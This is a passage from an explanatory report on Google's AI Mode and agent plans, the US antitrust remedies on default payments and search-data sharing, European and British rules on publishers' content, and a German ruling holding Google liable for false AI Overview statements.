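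The gap will probably narrow, because Google only recently began selling advertisements in AI Mode outside the United States. Whether it closes depends on how much AI Mode earns in the United States, where the advertisements have run longest, and only Google has that figure.

Google can also influence how many queries go to AI Mode. Two days after the results, one user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from the search box in a private Chrome window, and some news sites interpreted this as a retreat from AI Mode. The button still appeared in the user's other sessions, Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce the change, and Google often tests such changes on a few people. Rijo sees no sign that Google is giving up on AI Mode, since it was adding AI Mode advertisements in new countries that same week.

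### The plans for 2027

Google's longer-term plans would take search further from the page of links. In October 2026, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave some employees a document about turning search into a "personal knowledge agent", according to a Business Insider report summarized in *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* (Schwartz, 2026). The agent would learn a user's interests, offer advice without being asked and eventually act on the user's behalf. Google would need users to share more personal information, and would also want material that has been hard to obtain, such as textbooks and expert medical content (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’*). The document proposes this direction for 2027 but sets no launch date (EconoTimes, 2026, *Internal Google Roadmap Envisions Search That Learns, Advises and Acts*).

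Google has already announced simpler agents. In May it promised "information agents" that watch the web for something the user wants, such as a flat that meets a list of requirements, and send an update when they find it. It planned to offer them first to its paying AI subscribers. It also promised to help with more kinds of booking and to telephone some local businesses for users.

An agent of this kind could widen the gap in advertising revenue. If it watches prices for a month and then orders the washing machine, the buyer may never see a page on which a shop could advertise. Google could charge the shop for the sale instead of the click, or charge the user a subscription. A fee for a completed sale could be worth far more than a fee for a click, but it would also give Google a reason to favour the shops that pay it, and the user would have no list of links to check for this bias.

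## Court and regulator rulings on defaults, search data and publishers' content

Google can move people into AI Mode partly because so many already start their searches there. In *United States v. Google*, filed in October 2020, the US Department of Justice and a group of states accused the company of illegally protecting that position. Judge Amit Mehta agreed in August 2024. His later orders determine what help OpenAI, Perplexity and other makers of answer engines can demand from Google, but they don't help publishers. Regulators in Britain and the European Union have taken up the publishers' complaints, and a German court has held Google liable for false statements in an AI Overview.

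### Paying to be the default

The case concerned Google's payments to browser developers, wireless carriers and phone makers to make it the default search engine. The partners included Apple, Mozilla, Verizon, AT&T, Samsung and Motorola, according to the California Lawyers Association. According to Mehta's court, the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google paid more than $26 billion for default placement in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

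US law allows a company to become a monopoly by having the best product, but not to keep its monopoly by shutting out rivals. Mehta found that Google's contracts illegally shut out rivals. The contracts ran for years, and Android phone makers earned a larger share of Google's advertising revenue if they made Google the default everywhere on a device. The contracts covered browsers and phones that handled half of all US queries. Another 20 percent came through copies of Chrome that people had installed themselves, so rivals could compete freely for only about 30 percent.

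The contracts also brought Google data. When someone searches for a replacement part for a 1990s sewing machine, clicks on the third link and doesn't come back, the engine learns that the third page was probably the right one. One of Google's ranking systems used 13 months of queries and clicks, which the District Court equated to more than 17 years of Bing's. Google was therefore collecting this data about 16 times as fast:

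17 × 12 ÷ 13 ≈ 16

Better results attracted more users, whose searches gave Google more data and more money to spend on the next round of contracts. Google's share of US searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020, when its share on phones was nearly 95 percent.

Google is appealing the finding, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Mehta accepted that Google had the better search engine, and Apple's Eddy Cue testified that it was still the best choice for Apple's customers. But Mehta thought the contracts had helped keep it the best, so its quality could not fully excuse them.

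### What Mehta refused and what he ordered

The government asked the court to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for default placement. Judge Mehta refused both requests on September 2, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that he chose to set rules for Google's conduct rather than break up the company.

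| Measure | Decision | Main reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome, and possibly of Android later | Refused | Google had not used either to impose the illegal restraints |
| Ban on payments for default placement | Refused for now | Risk of harm to phone makers, browser developers and consumers |
| Screens asking people to choose a search engine | Refused | No proof that they increase competition |
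| Ban on exclusive contracts | Ordered | Also covers Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app |
| Sharing of index data | Ordered in part | One copy for each qualifying competitor |
| Sharing of data on queries and clicks | Ordered in part | At least two copies, up to a limit |
| Supplying search results and advertisements to competitors | Ordered | Mostly on ordinary commercial terms |
| More control for publishers over Google's use of their pages | Refused | Unrelated to the illegal contracts |

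Under the contract rules, Google cannot require a phone maker to install Search or Gemini in order to get Google's app store. It cannot make payment for one product depend on the placement of another, or on a partner keeping its products in place for more than a year. It also cannot forbid partners to offer a rival search engine or chatbot, so Samsung could accept Google's payments for search and still install ChatGPT.

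Whether to ban the payments was the hardest decision, because Mehta thought the case for a ban was sound. The payments give Google's partners a strong reason to keep it as the default. He decided against a ban partly because he expected many partners to keep Google even without payment, since their customers want it. Google would then save tens of billions of dollars and have the same traffic. Partners that did switch would probably earn less, because rivals would no longer have to outbid Google. Mozilla said that losing the payments could put Firefox out of business. Mehta also cited Allcott and colleagues' estimate that users would be worse off if Bing became the default everywhere.

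Without a ban on Google's payments for default placement, annual contracts let rivals bid more often, but they still have to outbid Google, which earns more from each search. Suppose Google makes $10 a year from the searches on one phone and pays the manufacturer $4. A rival that makes only $3 from the same phone can't match that, even if it hands over all $3. ChatGPT is in a similar position, because its advertising revenue per query is a small fraction of Google's.

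Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that Mehta let Google keep its competitive weapons after finding that it had broken the law. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government. The criticism is strongest on payments, since Mehta admitted that these could weaken his other remedies. He said he would reconsider a ban on them if competition did not recover.

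### How generative AI changed the case

"The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote in the District Court's opinion. No witness had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines when he heard the original case in 2023, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 did.

Judge Mehta widened the remedies against Google to cover AI chatbots. Google argued that chatbots had no place in the order because they were not part of the search market in which it had broken the law. Mehta replied that Google was merging search and chatbots through AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that it should not be able to carry its dominance from search into chatbots. The ban on exclusive contracts therefore covers Gemini, and AI companies can receive the search data that Google must share.

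But AI also made Mehta more cautious. Investors had long avoided search start-ups, but AI companies were now raising enormous sums, so he hoped that one with a better product could outbid Google for distribution. OpenAI had just announced raising $40 billion, enough to cover Google's payments for about a year and a half at their 2021 level. However, OpenAI had already told the court that it could not afford to compete with Google for a place on Samsung's phones.

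Cue's testimony also suggested that the market was already changing. He said that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots, and that only companies like OpenAI and Perplexity had a chance of displacing Google as Safari's default. Apple stood to lose billions of dollars from a payment ban, so it had an interest in persuading Mehta of this. Other evidence favoured stronger measures. Microsoft had added AI to Bing without winning any new default placement, and Neeva, an AI search engine, had closed because it could not get enough distribution. Mehta concluded that AI had improved search but had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics".

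The judge's compromise let Google keep paying for defaults but required it to share some search data with competitors. ChatGPT's later growth partly supports his belief that a new product could reach people without being the default. It gives weaker support to his hope that such products would compete for the defaults themselves, because most of ChatGPT's users came to it directly.

### An index and a place to start

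An answer engine needs both an index to find pages and a place where people will ask it questions. OpenAI's Nick Turley told the court that the company had neither. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI says it would be happy to scoop up Google’s Chrome*, quoted him as saying that powerful competitors "control the access points for how people discover products". Turley also said that the data behind Google's index would help OpenAI develop its own index faster.

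Makers of answer engines can now ask for that data, but they must first qualify. The government's draft covered only companies that planned to compete "in" the search market. Mehta changed this to "in or with" so that a company whose chatbot does many other things could be included. The District Court named OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity as the kind of company it meant to include. An applicant must meet data security standards, show the government that it plans to invest and compete, and pose no risk to national security.

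Google must supply qualifying companies, at cost, with a list of the pages in its web index. The list gives each page's address, marks duplicates, and shows when Google first saw and last crawled the page, how likely it is to be spam, and what type of device it suits. It does not include Google's scores for the pages' quality and popularity. It also does not include the pages themselves, so companies still have to crawl them.

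The list of addresses would help most with obscure pages. Turley said OpenAI did not know that some of the sources it needed existed. But having an address doesn't give a crawler permission to read the page, so the list may include newspaper articles whose publishers block the answer engine's crawler.

The data on queries and clicks would show which results people chose. Before sharing it, Google has to remove anything that could identify a person, which may make the data much less useful. One common method deletes every query that too few people have made. A search for a rare disease in a small town could reveal who made it, but competitors most need to learn from rare searches. When Google shared search data under EU law, its privacy filters excluded 99 percent of queries, according to testimony before the District Court. The usefulness of this remedy therefore depends largely on technical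 choices that Mehta left to a committee of experts and further consultation.

Syndication, in which Google supplies its search results to a competitor, could help sooner. Licences last five years, and in the first year a competitor may use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its queries. It could send Google its hardest queries and answer the rest from its own index. The permitted share then falls, to push the competitor to become independent. Mehta chose 40 percent because 38.7 percent of desktop searches on Bing were for queries that people made fewer than 100 times in a year.

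Google had refused OpenAI this kind of access in 2024, so syndication is a gain for answer engines. But they have to pay a commercial price, might have to pay for each search when they split a question into several, and can't copy the results into their own index. Mehta rejected a lower price after Brave, a small company with its own search index, warned that cheap results from Google would encourage competitors that merely rebrand them. Cheap results would also have ruined Brave's business of selling its own results.

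Mehta refused to make Google share the data it uses to train its AI models, because the government had not shown that Google's search data made its AI products better than its competitors'. Google's advantage in search was clear from the evidence, but he found that the Gemini app was no more accurate than other leading chatbots.

### The appeals and the dispute over compliance

The two sides could not agree on what the September opinion required, so Mehta decided the terms in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, issued on December 5, 2025. The judgment lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

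In September 2025, the Department of Justice announced that it had won "significant remedies". But by July 2026, government lawyers were asking the federal appeals court in Washington to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states want the court to ban payments for default placement on phones. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

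Google wants the appeals court to overturn the 2024 finding. If the court does so, the remedies would lose their basis, including answer engines' right to the data. Both sides have asked for a quick hearing, on December 9, 2026 at the earliest, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision could take months after that.

The two sides are still arguing about what the judgment requires. In October 2026 Google told Mehta's court that the enforcers were trying to impose unreasonable measures that went beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Delays from such disputes favour Google, because the judgment has a fixed term and AI companies are choosing now whether to build an index, rent one or do without one.

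### Why publishers cannot simply block Google

The government had also asked Judge Mehta to let publishers choose which Google products could use their pages. That would have let a newspaper appear in Google's search links without supplying text for AI Overviews.

Google already offered a control called Google-Extended, which lets a publisher keep its pages out of the training of Google's general AI models and out of the Gemini app's answers. It has no effect on AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of search. To keep its pages out of AI Overviews, a publisher had to either forbid snippets or block the crawler that collects pages for search. Blocking the crawler would leave its articles out of Google's index and unlikely to appear among the links, even if Google knew their addresses from other sites. The District Court described publishers as "caught between a rock and a hard place".

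Blocking Google also hurts a newspaper more than it hurts Google. The newspaper loses all its visitors from Google search, while Google loses one source among many and can usually find the same news elsewhere. Publishers would have more power if they all blocked Google together, but each would gain by staying in its results while the others left.

Mehta refused to help publishers for two reasons. Google had broken the law through its contracts with phone makers and browser developers, and an antitrust remedy has to fit the offence. Also, no publisher had testified. He did not doubt that generated answers were reducing visits to publishers' sites, and he did not rule that Google treats publishers fairly. He left that question to regulators and to cases that publishers bring themselves.

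### Britain, the European Union and the publishers' suits

Carugati warned in 2023 that answer engines might impose unfair terms on the publishers whose pages they use, and argued that competition authorities should act early. The UK Competition and Markets Authority has the most direct power to do so. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal designation that lets the regulator set rules for a powerful company without first proving wrongdoing. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode.

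In January 2026 the authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their pages out of these generated answers while remaining in ordinary search, and that it credit sources clearly. Google said it was exploring new controls but warned that they must not make search fragmented or confusing. In June Google began testing a switch with British site owners. The switch does most of what the authority proposed on opting out, but only some owners had it by August.

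The switch gives publishers a choice they lacked in the American case, but it may not bring back many visitors. When a newspaper opts out, Google can still write an overview from other sites and place it above the newspaper's link, where it would draw clicks away. A publisher that opts out also loses any clicks its citations brought. The switch is more useful to a site with original material, such as an investigation or a product test, because Google can't easily replace that material.

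The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying publishers fairly or letting them refuse while keeping their place in search. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI. It could end in a fine or binding commitments, but opening it does not mean the Commission has found an offence. Google replied that the complaint risked stifling innovation in a market that was more competitive than ever.

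The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share data on rankings, queries and clicks with other search engines on fair terms. In January 2026 the Commission began separate proceedings to specify how Google must do this, including how to make the data anonymous and whether providers of AI chatbots can have it. Mehta faced the same questions. If Google's filters still remove 99 percent of queries, a right to the data will be of little use. Google said that it already licensed the data and that further rules would endanger people's privacy.

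In the United States, Chegg, which sells homework help, sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued that September. Both filed in the court where Mehta sits. They argue that Google uses its search monopoly to extract material for its answers, because a publisher that refuses to supply it loses its search traffic. Most of the claims against Perplexity, which has no comparable supply of visitors to withhold, concern copying instead. Google called Penske's claims "meritless" and said that AI Overviews make people search more and create new opportunities for sites to be discovered.

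The finding that Google holds a monopoly helps these publishers, but they must also show that its terms harmed competition and that they lost money as a result. Judge Mehta did not have that evidence in 2025. Measurements of lost clicks have improved since then, but an average across many websites does not prove how much any one company lost.

### Who is responsible for a false answer

A court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in an AI Overview, as Bonk (2026) reported on June 10 in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*.

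A search engine links to pages that other people wrote. If one of those pages falsely accuses a plumber of fraud, the plumber can sue its author, but many countries protect the search engine, at least until someone tells it about the problem. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court ruled that Google does not have to check pages before linking to them and must act only when it learns of an obvious violation. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects websites from most claims over information that someone else provided.

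When a generated answer contains a false statement, the search company may be the only party that could be held responsible. Suppose that a local newspaper correctly reports that a plumber complained to the police about a fraud, and Google's AI Overview turns this into a claim that the plumber was accused of fraud. Google's model wrote the only false sentence, so if Google is not responsible for it, nobody is. A featured snippet falls between an ordinary search result and a generated answer, because Google chooses the passage but a publisher wrote it.

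Germany's highest civil court considered a similar problem in 2013, in the case of a businessman whose name Google's search box completed with the words for "Scientology" and "fraud". The court treated these suggestions as Google's own content, even though software generated them from what other people had typed. But it held Google responsible only if the company failed to act after a complaint. An overview goes further than a suggestion because it contains claims written in full sentences.

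Waiting for a complaint also works less well with generated text. Once Google removes a link, it stays removed, but overviews change from one search to the next, so the same false claim may return in different words. To prevent that, Google would have to suppress the claim or stop showing overviews for that person's name.

Citing sources that readers can check is a weak defence for Google if the cited page does not support the overview's statement, and few people open the page anyway. Google's usual reply to criticism, that the vast majority of overviews are accurate, does not help either, because a court considering the plumber's case has to decide whether one statement was false and harmful. Perplexity argues that it is not liable for automated responses to users' prompts. Google would find that harder to argue about AI Overviews, since people often get one after typing only a name into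 a search box.

Liability could make answers more careful but also less common. Google earns little or nothing from most searches for a plumber's name and could lose a lawsuit over any of them. The cheapest precaution would be to show only links for such searches, without an overview.
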